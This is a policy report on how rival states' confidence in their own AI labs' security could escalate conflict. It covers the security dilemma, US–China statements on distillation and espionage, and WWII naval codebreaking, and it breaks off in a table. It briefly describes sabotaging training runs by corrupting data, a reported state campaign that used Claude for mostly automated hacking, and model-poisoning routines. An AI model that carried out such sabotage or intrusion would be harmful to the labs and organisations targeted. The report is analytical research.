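# Escalation risks when rival states each believe their own AI labs secure and the other's open to attack

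## What the two beliefs are and how they could lead to conflict

The leading AI labs, which train the most capable AI models, are in the United States and China. Many American politicians and executives talk of a race between the two countries towards artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, collect examples of that talk, but add that China does not yet appear determined to race. In such a race, a rival's labs are worth stealing from and damaging, so each government has to judge how well its own labs and the rival's can keep intruders out.

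Trouble may start when two rival governments each believe their own AI labs are secure and the other's are open to attack. This report calls that situation paired confidence. At most one of the governments can have the advantage it thinks it has.

In a hypothetical case, countries A and B are in a dispute over a blockaded strait. A's intelligence service has had hidden access to the network of B's main AI lab for a year, and it tells the president that it could sabotage B's next model within days. It adds that A's own lab is secure, because the security staff have looked for intruders and found none. The same evening, B's intelligence chief tells B's leaders nearly the same thing about A's lab and their own. Both delegations enter the talks thinking they have an advantage the other side lacks, so neither offers much. On the third day, an engineer at B's lab finds unfamiliar code on a server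 that manages training. B's leaders have until morning to decide whether someone put it there to read files or to destroy them.

### What a rival could copy or damage

Espionage means entering a system to copy information without disrupting its operation. In an AI lab, the most obvious thing to copy is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because whoever has them can run the model without paying to train it. A spy may also want the lab's methods, such as its code, data preparation and notes on failed experiments, which help a rival train its next model.

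Sabotage means damaging, slowing or corrupting a system or project. One target is the training run, the long computation on thousands of chips that sets the model's weights. An intruder could halt it, or quietly alter the data or code so that the model comes out worse and nobody knows why. The other target is the data centre itself, with its chips, power supply and cooling. Rendall and colleagues mention cyberattacks and strikes on data centres as ways to stop a rival's programme, but doubt that cyberattacks alone would be enough to stop it.

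Delaney points out in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* that satellite pictures and public records give a government a fair estimate of how much computing power a rival has. But they give little idea of which algorithms the rival runs or what its models can do. To learn that, a state needs spies inside the rival's labs.

Dependence on spies could also lead each state to believe its own labs secure and the other's vulnerable, even if both governments reason sensibly. A government learns of its rival's weaknesses whenever its own spies succeed, but it learns of its own weaknesses only when it catches the rival's spies, and it does not catch the best of them. Both governments therefore collect more evidence of the other's weaknesses than of their own. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already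 compromised it, and that two states could go to war with each believing its chances were good.

How wrong the two governments are depends on how secure the labs actually are. If both countries' labs are open to attack, each government is right about its rival and wrong about itself, so sabotage and retaliation in kind would both work. If both countries' labs are secure, each government is wrong about its rival, so sabotage would fail and might expose the attacker. If only one country's labs are secure, its government is right about both countries and the other government is wrong about both. These cases are simplified, since a lab may be able to stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service.

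### The security dilemma

A state that wants only to be safe can still frighten its neighbours. John Herz called this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them fear attack, so they gather power. This alarms the others, who prepare for the worst, and the competition goes on because nobody ever feels entirely safe. Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) gives the example of the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but any fleet large enough for that could also cut off German trade and seize German colonies, whatever the British intended.

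Jervis then found that two variables explain much of why the dilemma is severe in some cases and mild in others. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, that is, whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory or to hold one's own. When attack has the advantage, waiting is dangerous, and even a peaceful state may do best by moving first. A frightened state can instead strengthen its defences when defence has the advantage, with little threat to others. The other variable is whether observers can tell defensive weapons and policies from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade another country, so a state that relies on them shows something about its intentions. The worst of the four combinations, which Jervis labels "doubly dangerous", is when attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence.

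Offense and defense are hard to tell apart in the case of AI labs. Hidden access to a rival's network is equally useful for spying and sabotage. Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma, which Kello (2017) discusses in *The Security Dilemma of Cyberspace*, a review of Buchanan's book. Jervis argues that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and hidden access depends on surprise because it loses most of its value once the victim knows of it.

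Hardening, which means making a lab harder to enter or damage, looks like the fort in this comparison. But forts can cause alarm too. Jervis cites a 1936 remark by the German foreign minister, as reported by Churchill. The minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border, central European countries would see that France could not enter German territory and would rethink their foreign policies. A government whose labs are out of reach might likewise feel free to push harder elsewhere.

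It is harder to say whether attack or defence has the advantage when the target is an AI lab. Jervis could not settle this even for tanks and anti-tank missiles after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, when early analyses favoured the defence and later ones cast doubt on them. Paired confidence also complicates his scheme, because a government that holds the two beliefs thinks attack has the advantage abroad and defence has it at home. One state's security may be good enough relative to its rival's for that to be true, but it cannot be true for both states.

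### Misperception and mutual optimism

Jervis writes that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. In 1914 the armies of Europe believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other's mobilisation and gain an insurmountable lead, so they rushed to attack. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. At sea, the same governments knew that mines, submarines and coastal forts favoured the defence, so their navies began the war preparing to defend themselves.

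Jervis had already written about such errors in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). His 1978 article describes two that reinforce each other. A leader fails to see that his own arms frighten other states, so when they arm in response, he takes their arming as proof that they are aggressive. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and he compared any nation that felt threatened by it to the guilty man who flees when nobody is chasing him. A government that has broken into a rival's lab merely to watch could make the same mistake when the rival reacts with fury. Leaders who understand the security dilemma can still misjudge a rival. In the 1930s British leaders, anxious to avoid needless conflict, took Hitler for a man with limited grievances.

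States can also misjudge who would win a conflict. Mutual optimism means that both sides expect to do well, so at least one must be wrong. The idea owes most to the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey, who studied more than 200 years of wars for *The Causes of War* (1973), now in its fourth edition. He found that the leaders on each side usually expected to defeat the other, or that one side expected victory and the other at least expected to avoid defeat. *The Paradoxes of War*, Lehmann's review of the new edition, quotes him as saying that no war is accidental, although leaders may not intend its length, its bloodiness or their own defeat. A state that overrates its strength will also demand too much in negotiations, so mutual optimism can block a settlement that would suit both sides better than fighting.

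Paired confidence would be a narrow form of mutual optimism, with each government expecting its sabotage to work and its own labs to be secure. We can't tell from Blainey's finding how dangerous that is, because it covers only governments that went to war. Both sides may have been just as hopeful in many crises that ended without one. In *Causes of War*, Van Evera argues that five conditions make war more likely, including false optimism, a first-strike advantage and shifts in relative power. He thinks false optimism is the only one of the five that is still common in reality, though policymakers often believe the others are present when they are not.

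### Two reasons to attack early

A state launches a preventive attack because it thinks its rival will probably be stronger or better protected later. It launches a pre-emptive attack because it believes the rival is about to attack. A government may consider a preventive attack for years, but it usually has only days or hours to decide on a pre-emptive one.

Writers on AI do not always distinguish pre-emption from prevention. Delaney writes of "pre-emptive war" to stop a rival from reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but that is prevention in the sense used here. The argument is that a country with superintelligence might gain so large a lead that nobody could hold it to its earlier agreements, so its rivals may prefer to act while they still can. Jervis quotes Bismarck both for and against preventive war. Bismarck called it "suicide from fear of death",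 but also said that no government which thought war inevitable would be so foolish as to let the enemy choose the moment.

Fear of pre-emption can also build on itself. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling asked whether two rational players who both understood their predicament could still become victims of it. Suppose A thinks there is a small chance that B will attack. B can work out that A thinks so and might strike first to be safe, which gives B a new reason to strike. A can work that out as well. Schelling calls this a "multiplier" effect, in which each side's fear of what the other fears raises the chance of an attack. The process stops if both sides have a reliable means of hitting back. In a passage that Econlib quotes from his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling observes that two duellists would gain nothing by shooting early if both were sure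 of living long enough to return fire.

Fear drives this spiral, and each state's confidence in its own lab removes some of that fear. A government that thinks its lab is secure has no need to strike first to save it. Jervis made a similar point about the 1950s, when the superpowers relied on vulnerable weapons. He argued that the decade would have been more dangerous if leaders had understood how exposed they were and felt more pressure to strike first. Overconfidence about one's own lab might therefore keep a crisis calm, at least until something destroys that confidence.

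### Four pairs of beliefs

The predictions below are inferences rather than findings, because they apply the reasoning of Jervis, Schelling and Blainey about armies and missiles to AI labs.

| What the two governments believe | What they expect from sabotage | Likely behaviour | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each thinks itself secure and the rival open (paired confidence) | It would work, and a reply in kind would fail | Both keep hidden access, bargain hard and treat sabotage as a cheap option | One or both discover their mistake in the middle of a crisis |
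| Each thinks itself open, and the rival too | It would work, and so would the reply | Restraint if each could still hit back; otherwise a rush to strike first | Reciprocal fear of surprise attack |
| Both think all labs secure | It would fail | Little sabotage; effort goes into research and further hardening | The side that is losing the race has no quiet way to slow the other and may consider force |
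| Both correctly see that one side has the advantage | It would work in one direction only | The stronger side spies and makes demands; the weaker concedes or hardens in a hurry | The weaker side attacks by other means before the gap grows |

If both governments believe their own labs are open to attack, the outcome depends on what a first attack would destroy. The hackers who would retaliate probably work for an intelligence service or an army, so they could still act after a lab was sabotaged. The labs would then be like cities under nuclear deterrence. Neither side can protect its cities, but each can retaliate if they are hit, and Jervis regards this as equivalent to a strong defence in its effect on stability. The comparison is weaker if the lab's own models do much of the hacking, because sabotaging the lab would then reduce the state's ability to retaliate.

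A one-sided advantage that everybody sees is unfair to the weaker country, but it may be fairly peaceful because the two countries agree on who is ahead. Blainey's finding, as reported by Lehmann, that a decisive victory tends to produce a longer peace gives some support to this idea. But Jervis warns that a state that is safe because it is stronger than the rest can use that safety to exploit them, and that they will arm in response.

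### Three routes to conflict

Leaders' confidence in their own lab's security can make sabotaging a rival's lab look less risky than it is. Suppose A's leaders want to slow B's lab, and their advisers say that B could not do the same to them. They approve an operation that they would have refused had they thought their own lab exposed. B might then retaliate successfully, or the operation might fail and be traced, revealing A's hostile intent without slowing B's lab. Either way, A's leaders face harm they had not accounted for, in a crisis they have made worse. Historical evidence for this route would have to show leaders choosing sabotage partly because they underrated their own exposure. Cases in which they understood the risk and went ahead anyway would count against it.

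A discovered intrusion can look like preparation for sabotage. In the invented case, B's leaders cannot tell from the code alone what it is for. Paired confidence makes their position worse, because they had thought the lab secure and must now wonder what else their staff have missed. The two countries may go from paired confidence to mutual fear within a few hours, with little time to think about what the other side intended. B's leaders could still take the calmer view that spies are always looking and that nothing has been damaged yet. Past intrusions can help show how often governments take that view.

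Finally, a government may feel pressure to strike before its rival improves its security. Jervis remarks that a state must use highly vulnerable weapons before the enemy attacks them. Hidden access to a network is a weapon of this kind, because one software update or password change may end it. If A's spies learn that B is about to rebuild its security, A has to choose between using its access now and probably losing it. B's discovery of an intrusion can lead directly to this preventive motive for A, because B's natural response is to improve its security.

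Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and policymakers may dismiss it as science fiction. An attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The two leading countries also both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues grant that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again to deny a rival a decisive lead. Their doubts apply less to covert sabotage, which a government could hope to keep well short of war.

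All three routes assume, to differing degrees, that governments hold these beliefs about their own labs and the other side's. Whether any state holds them is an open question. The first place to look is the public statements of the United States and China.

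## What the United States and China say about the security of AI labs

In public statements from 2025 and 2026, Americans repeatedly warn that Chinese spies can reach American labs, while Chinese officials describe American models as a danger to China. Most statements from these years do not express the belief that a country's own labs are secure and its rival's are open to attack.

Many of these statements are not about security. A politician who says his country leads in AI is not commenting on whether its labs can keep intruders out. Much of the American talk of "theft" is about distillation, which involves no break-in.

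### The dispute over distillation

Distillation means training an AI model to give answers similar to those of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model a huge number of questions, through ordinary subscriptions or an API (an interface that lets customers' software query the model directly), and trains its own model on the answers. The developer never enters the other company's network, does not get the weights or the code, and cannot halt a training run. Even a lab that no spy could enter would be open to distillation while it sold its model to the public.

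In February 2026 OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that employees of the Chinese lab DeepSeek had found ways around its access restrictions. According to Just Security, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude model. The White House took up the complaint in April in a memo by its science and technology chief, Michael Kratsios. He said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

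The fullest accusation came on 8 September 2026 in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' AI strategy. The companies allegedly spread their requests over many accounts and used cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. They also allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). This conduct is more like evading a ban on using a service than breaking into a lab's systems. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about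 it. According to CyberScoop, they said Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it.

Beijing rejected the charge the next day. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Mao credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false allegations. The Commerce Ministry responded at greater length in a statement, which appears in Chinese and English in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and said that American companies' own reports disclose extensive distillation of Chinese models. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to contain Chinese AI companies.

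The ministry had made a similar argument in the summer, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* shows that the ministry denied the distillation but also defended the practice as common in both countries. The two arguments are compatible, but Beijing would have less need for the second if it expected everyone to accept the first.

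Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the allegations were still contested (*As the World Debates the Risks of AI*, 2026). Distillation is standard practice across the industry, she said, but the agencies had made the narrower charge that Chinese firms used unauthorised access to extract restricted capabilities. In his testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026), Lohn treats distillation separately from hacking and finds it unclear whether American law on computer fraud, copyright or economic espionage forbids the practice.

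Even if the agencies are right, their advisory is weak evidence that anyone has broken into an American lab, because a company that already had Claude's weights would have less reason to send Claude millions of questions. Theft is still possible, since a Chinese intelligence service might steal weights and not share them with companies. Distillation also creates a risk for the copier. A Chinese lab that trains on an American model's answers gives the American company some influence over its training data, even if nobody enters the lab's network. Lohn notes that leaked Anthropic code contained a routine for poisoning models that try to copy the company's product.

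Politicians tend to blur the difference. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, called distillation the technical word for stealing and copying American models, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Leaders who hear this often enough may overestimate how far American labs have been penetrated, which is the opposite of the error in paired confidence.

### What Americans say of American labs

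The heads of AI labs have said for some time that foreign spies are targeting their companies. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that he expected foreign intelligence services to be targeting his company, and assumed that some had already obtained sensitive information from American AI developers. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he was thinking mainly of algorithmic secrets, some of them only a few lines of code. An employee could memorise a secret that short and take it out of the building without being stopped by network defences.

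A month later Gladstone AI, an American consultancy on AI and national security, published *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), by Jeremie and Edouard Harris. It argued that leading labs were too poorly protected to keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that relatively cheap attacks could put a top data centre out of action for months. Many of the components in those data centres come from China, so damaged parts might be slow to replace. The report is advocacy from a firm whose business is advising on such dangers, and its public edition leaves out details that outsiders would need to check its claims.

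The labs' own security standards are more specific than speeches. The usual yardstick is a set of five levels from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Nevo and colleagues (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, defined each level by the kind of attacker a lab could probably withstand:

| Level | Attacker the lab could probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who try many targets and put moderate effort into each |
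| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable intelligence services |
| 5 | Those services' top-priority operations |

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* concluded that the fifth and highest of its security levels was out of reach at the time, and that labs would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 standard, part of its own security scale, to its model Claude Opus 4. The standard was meant to protect the model's weights against most attackers, including criminal groups. Anthropic explicitly excluded state programmes that target the company with novel attacks or recruited insiders, so it was not claiming to be secure against them. On RAND's scale this is closer to level 3 than to level 4. The exclusion is good evidence of what Anthropic believes about its own security,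 because the company could have worded this technical policy more flatteringly.

Lohn, who leads a team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, came to a similar view in April 2026. He told the commission that many American AI companies are young, have little experience of sophisticated espionage and make money by giving access to their technology on a vast scale. They are also becoming more attractive targets. Mythos, an Anthropic model unusually good at finding software flaws, is not open to the public, so China would have to steal it to learn what it can do. The companies also know of thousands of newly discovered software flaws that nobody has repaired, and a spy could turn these into tools for further break-ins. Lohn wants Congress to require developers to prove they can protect their technology before they receive public support.

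Warnings of Chinese espionage also dominated a hearing of the House Select Committee on China on 25 June 2026. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a campaign that combined hacking, human spies, academic collaboration and commercial investment. Magnier (2026) reports in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* that others objected to the breadth of some remedies. John Yang, head of the civic group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer". Yang and Shedd disagreed about whom to suspect, but both assumed that Beijing was trying to steal secrets.

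Jacob Coxon spent three years on pre-training, the first and longest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He told the podcaster Patrick Bet-David that he was 90% sure China already had spies inside both companies. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026) reports that colleagues discussed the subject, sometimes as a joke, and that Coxon named no suspects and said he wanted no witch hunt. He also said that the companies ran no background checks on staff who work on something that could become a superweapon.

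UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜* notes that Coxon gave no evidence for his claim about Chinese spies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible on social media. His objection has force, because suspicion would fall on people who have done nothing wrong. Chinese researchers make up 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States, according to figures from the think tank MacroPolo that UDN cites. Coxon expects a ban on Chinese nationals at the labs and says it would be sad, because they are his friends.

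Coxon's 90% is a statement of personal confidence, not a measurement. A researcher would know whether his employer had vetted him, but he would have no special way of knowing whether a colleague reported to Beijing. The interview does show that a recent employee of both companies thinks their security is poor. Coxon also argues that an American lead is worth little because China can hack in and copy it at any time, and that the two countries should therefore seek an agreement.

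In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Claude to run a largely automated spying campaign. According to Nguyen's *Scaling Intelligence*, Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, against roughly thirty targets. The newsletter *AI Roundup 144* reports that humans stepped in at only four to six important decisions. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (United States Cybersecurity Magazine, 2026). Because the hackers used Anthropic's product against other organisations, their success does not show that they could enter Anthropic's own network. Lohn adds that their techniques were ordinary, and that the advantage lay in how many approaches the AI could try. A lab's managers could reasonably read the episode as a warning that similar attacks will be aimed at them next.

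### What Americans say of Chinese labs

American officials talk mostly about what Chinese labs take and much less about how well those labs guard what they have. ABC News reports that on the day of the September advisory, Bessent said China could "never get ahead" of the United States in AI because it distils American models. He compared this to copying homework over someone's shoulder, which cannot earn a better mark than the original. His remarks express confidence in America's lead, and could even make Chinese labs seem hardly worth breaking into. President Trump likewise said that America leads China and that he wants to keep it that way, according to an Agence France-Presse (AFP) report in Hürriyet Daily News.

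Private security firms have reported specific flaws at Chinese companies that train AI models. In January 2025 Wiz, a cloud-security company based in New York, reported that DeepSeek had left a database containing chat histories and secret keys open on the internet, and that DeepSeek closed it after Wiz got in touch. In September 2026 Calif, an American firm, said that it had used AI to build a hacking tool that could get into personal accounts on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. Tencent, which owns WeChat and also trains AI models, said that it had fixed the problem. A misconfigured database and a flaw in a messaging app reveal little about the security of the computers on which a company trains its next model, but an American official who read both reports might still conclude that Chinese technology companies are careless.

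There is also less to steal from Chinese labs than from American ones. Several of them publish the weights of their best models, which anyone can copy legally, and Lohn says that Chinese companies now lead in open models. An American spy would still want whatever the labs have not released, but an American belief that Chinese labs are easy to enter would matter mainly for sabotage, which officials have little reason to discuss in public.

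### What Chinese sources say of Chinese labs

The most authoritative Chinese statement is an article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on 13 September 2026 in *Zhongguo Wangxin*, a magazine on internet policy. His ministry spies abroad and hunts foreign spies at home. World Journal's *中國國安部長警告：AI恐成為外國勢力 威脅共產黨統治* calls the article Beijing's most senior and detailed account so far of the security risks of AI.

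Chen lists six risks in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), carried by the Chinese financial news site JRJ. The first is the political risk that hostile forces could use AI to mass-produce rumours and stir up discontent. Two others concern hacking and espionage. Chen says AI has made hacking cheaper and faster, which puts China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He says foreign intelligence agencies use AI to collect state data, trade secrets and personal information, and that Chinese users with little security awareness make this easier by entering sensitive material into foreign AI products. He also warns that popular open-source AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, can let outsiders take remote control of the machine.

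Chen's remarks suggest that he does not think China's networks are secure. But they concern the country as a whole, and none of the six headings singles out the AI labs. He could privately think that DeepSeek is well guarded and ordinary offices are very poorly protected. Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reports equally general remedies. Chen wants a monitoring platform, faster repair of weaknesses, and regular security guidance for companies and government departments.

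Like Coxon, Beijing appears to worry about people as a security risk. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal secrets about China's progress.

Mao Ning and the Commerce Ministry express confidence by speaking of China's self-reliance and strength. Like Bessent's claims, these are about ability. When AFP asked about the WeChat tool at her September press conference, Mao said that she was not familiar with the specifics and that China opposes the malicious use of AI. Kevin Xu, founder of the American technology fund Interconnected Capital, told AFP that AI safety problems "don't get litigated or go viral in public in China", according to Hürriyet Daily News. A Chinese lab's silence about its own weaknesses is therefore weaker evidence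 of confidence than an American lab's would be.

### What Chinese sources say of American labs

Chinese officials write about American labs mainly as makers of weapons. Chen names Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as landmarks in a new phase of hacking in which AI attacks AI. World Journal reports that Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads Chen's article as proof that Beijing sees foreign AI models as a direct threat and treats AI security as a contest between adversaries.

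Another Chinese complaint is about power and access. Under his fourth risk, Chen accuses unnamed countries of using national security as a pretext for export controls and closed systems. The Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of protecting a monopoly on computing power. *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), by researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, similarly describes distillation as a widely accepted technique that American labs have relabelled as theft.

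Unsurprisingly, none of these texts describes American labs as easy to break into. Beijing answers the distillation charge by saying that China built its AI by its own efforts, and a Chinese official who said OpenAI's defences were poor would invite the question of how he knew. American officials face the same problem when they talk about DeepSeek. So neither government can easily state in public the second belief in paired confidence, that the rival's labs are open to attack, even if it holds that belief firmly.

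### Why private belief may differ

At least one report describes Chinese officials as more fearful in private than in public. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, relaying Bloomberg's unnamed sources, says that officials who praise open AI in public privately worry that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, and resent having no access to it.

Secrecy could also make governments too confident in their own labs' security. An intelligence service with hidden access to a rival's lab will not announce it, and victims keep quiet too. A hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023, and the company did not tell the authorities. Critics quoted in Improve the News' *OpenAI Data Stolen in 2023 Hack* call that decision careless. The New York Times, which broke the story in 2024, reported that executives believed the hacker was a private individual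 with no link to a foreign government. They may have been right, but a lab that settles such questions by itself leaves its government with too favorable a view of its security. If this happens often, officials could come to believe the labs are secure without anyone having lied to them.

Many of those who warn about lab security also gain from doing so. Agencies that warn of Chinese spies can ask for money and powers, and so can Chen's ministry. Amodei asked for government help when he gave his warning, and he has long wanted tighter limits on AI chip sales to China. Lohn asks for more staff at CISA and the NSA, and Coxon wants the labs to slow down. These motives do not make the warnings false, but the speakers may sound more worried in public than they are in private. Labs also have a motive to reassure customers and investors, who dislike hearing that a company leaks. Anthropic's exclusion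 of state attackers goes against that motive, so it deserves more weight than the speeches.

American officials who run operations against Chinese labs work in secret and may not know what a security test at an American lab found. The American labs are private companies, and Lohn says that few laws force them to meet any security standard, so a president has no routine source of reliable reports on them. In China, the Ministry of State Security handles both foreign operations and security at home, which could give it a more balanced view. But it might also overstate the security of Chinese labs, since admitting that one was insecure would reflect badly on its own work.

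A government's actions can be a better guide to its beliefs than its statements. Lohn describes CISA as short of staff after layoffs, at a time when Washington accuses China of wholesale theft. Low spending on protecting the labs might suggest that Washington does not truly fear for them, but it does not show that anyone thinks they are safe. It could also result from cost, political quarrels over the agency or a view that moving fast is the best protection.

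Stronger proof that each government believes its own labs are secure and the other's are open to attack would have to come from inside those governments. The best evidence would be intelligence assessments, written before any crisis, that rated the rival's labs as easy to enter and the country's own as secure. Records of how leaders approved an operation against a rival's lab would also help, especially if they showed that nobody had asked what the rival could do in return. Negotiations might reveal these beliefs too. A government that held them would probably refuse a mutual promise to leave AI labs alone, because it would think it was giving up a real advantage for protection it did not need. The channel for AI incidents that the two countries agreed on in September 2026 does not test these beliefs, since neither side has to give up any access to use it.

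Public evidence makes it doubtful that the United States believes its own labs are secure, since lab executives, outside analysts and a former employee all describe them as exposed. The evidence on China is thinner and points to worry about the country's networks and people, with little on the labs themselves. Each state may plausibly believe that the other's labs are open to attack, but neither government has reason to admit it. Most of the worry voiced in public is about theft. Leaders who accept that spies copy their secrets might still believe that nobody could wreck a training run, which would be enough to make sabotaging a rival seem low-risk. Gladstone explicitly rejects that belief, but few of the other sources address it.

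The American and Chinese files that could settle the matter are closed. Some archives on older rivalries are open, and those from the Second World War show that two navies each read the other's messages while trusting their own codes.

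## Naval codes in the Second World War

During the Battle of the Atlantic, German submarines (U-boats) tried to cut Britain's supply line from North America. Germany read the cipher that guided Allied convoys (groups of merchant ships under escort), Britain read the U-boats' Enigma, and each navy trusted its own system for long periods. Both sides had to use radio, because Admiral Karl Dönitz directed groups of U-boats from headquarters on shore and the Allies steered convoys around the places where they thought the U-boats lay. Anyone could pick up the signals, so secrecy depended on the ciphers.

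In September 1942, British interrogators recorded a captured U-boat radioman talking to another prisoner, a commando. The radioman said that the Germans had often broken the British code, but that nobody would ever break the German navy's. The commando replied that everybody says that about his own code. The Naval Submarine League printed the exchange in its digest of a 1985 article by the historian Timothy Mulligan.

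### What each navy could read

The Allied system, Naval Cypher No. 3, was a book cipher. A clerk looked up each word or phrase in a code book, wrote down its number, and altered that number with figures from a printed table. In June 1941 the British reserved this cipher for messages between the British and American navies. The German Enigma machine scrambled letters through rotating wheels and a plugboard, and its operators changed the settings according to a secret schedule.

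The B-Dienst, the German navy's radio intelligence service, began to concentrate on Naval Cypher No. 3 in late 1941. Convoy messages were easier to break because they followed a set pattern of sailing reports, positions and meeting points. Their distinctive call signs also helped the Germans identify them and guess how each one began. The Admiralty's *Review of the Security of Naval Codes and Cyphers* (1945), which drew on captured German records and interrogations, found that the B-Dienst had made great progress by mid-February 1942. At times that year it read as much as 80% of the messages it intercepted. In December the British began to disguise the figures that told a recipient where in the cypher table to start. This set the Germans back, but by February 1943 they had recovered and sometimes knew a convoy's movements ten to twenty hours ahead. Most decrypts came too late to use. According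 to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website, the B-Dienst at its peak solved only 5 to 10% of its intercepts in time for Dönitz's tactical decisions.

In May 1941 a British boarding party seized an Enigma machine from the submarine U-110, and the British navy also captured cipher papers from German weather ships. By October Britain's codebreakers at Bletchley Park could read U-boat messages about 26 hours after transmission, and all 15 Allied convoys that month evaded the U-boats' patrol lines. The Atlantic U-boats then moved to a new Enigma cipher, Triton, which the Allies could not read until mid-December 1942.

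| Period | Germany and the British ciphers | Britain and the Atlantic U-boats' Enigma |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Read much of an older cipher, and was starting on No. 3 | Read it, about a day late |
| February to mid-December 1942 | Read No. 3, at times up to 80% of intercepts | Could not read it |
| Mid-December 1942 to early February 1943 | Lost much of its access to No. 3, then regained it | Read it |
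| February to 10 June 1943 | Read No. 3 again | Read it, with gaps of several days |
| After 10 June 1943 | Read almost nothing in the main convoy cipher | Read it almost always promptly from August |

For most of 1942 the Germans had an advantage, and only the British were wrong about the security of their own ciphers. In the spring of 1943, each navy was sending its most important orders in a cipher the other could read.

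Both sides acted on the messages they decoded. In March 1943 a decoded message probably helped the Germans attack convoys HX 229 and SC 122, their greatest success against convoys up to then. The Allies used their decrypts first to steer convoys away from danger and later, from the summer of 1943, to attack the meeting points where U-boats refuelled at sea. The effect of codebreaking on the outcome is harder to judge. Two convoys in three escaped detection in August and September 1942, when Bletchley could not read Triton, but fewer than half did in the first five months of 1943, when it usually could. The number of U-boats, long-range aircraft, radar and escort ships mattered more. Because losses had so many possible causes, neither side could easily tell from them that the other was reading its messages.

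### Why German investigators cleared Enigma

*Der Fall WICHER*, a declassified article by Meyer from the US National Security Agency, describes a warning the Germans received after they conquered Poland in 1939. Army codebreakers found deciphered German messages in Polish hands, which proved that the Poles had been reading Enigma for several years. The Polish officers whom the Germans questioned were too senior to know how it was done. German experts reasoned that an attack would need either a special deciphering machine or a long run on punched-card equipment, and they doubted that the Poles had gone to such trouble. As a precaution they tightened the procedure for sending message settings and raised the number of plug connections from six pairs to ten, but they did not conclude that Enigma itself was unsafe. Rivalry between agencies also hampered the Germans, since one army codebreaker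 kept the Polish documents and never let the armed forces' chief cryptanalyst see them.

Dönitz himself had doubts. In September 1941 he noticed that convoys were eluding his patrol lines, and he asked the Naval War Staff whether the enemy had the ciphers. On 19 September the staff told him that this did "not come into question", though it authorised a full investigation. Nine days later he learned that a British submarine had surprised two of his boats at a remote refuelling point, and he insisted that either the ciphers had been compromised or there was a traitor. The investigators reported on 24 October. They built their inquiry around four cases:

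| What had happened | How the investigators explained it |
|---|---|
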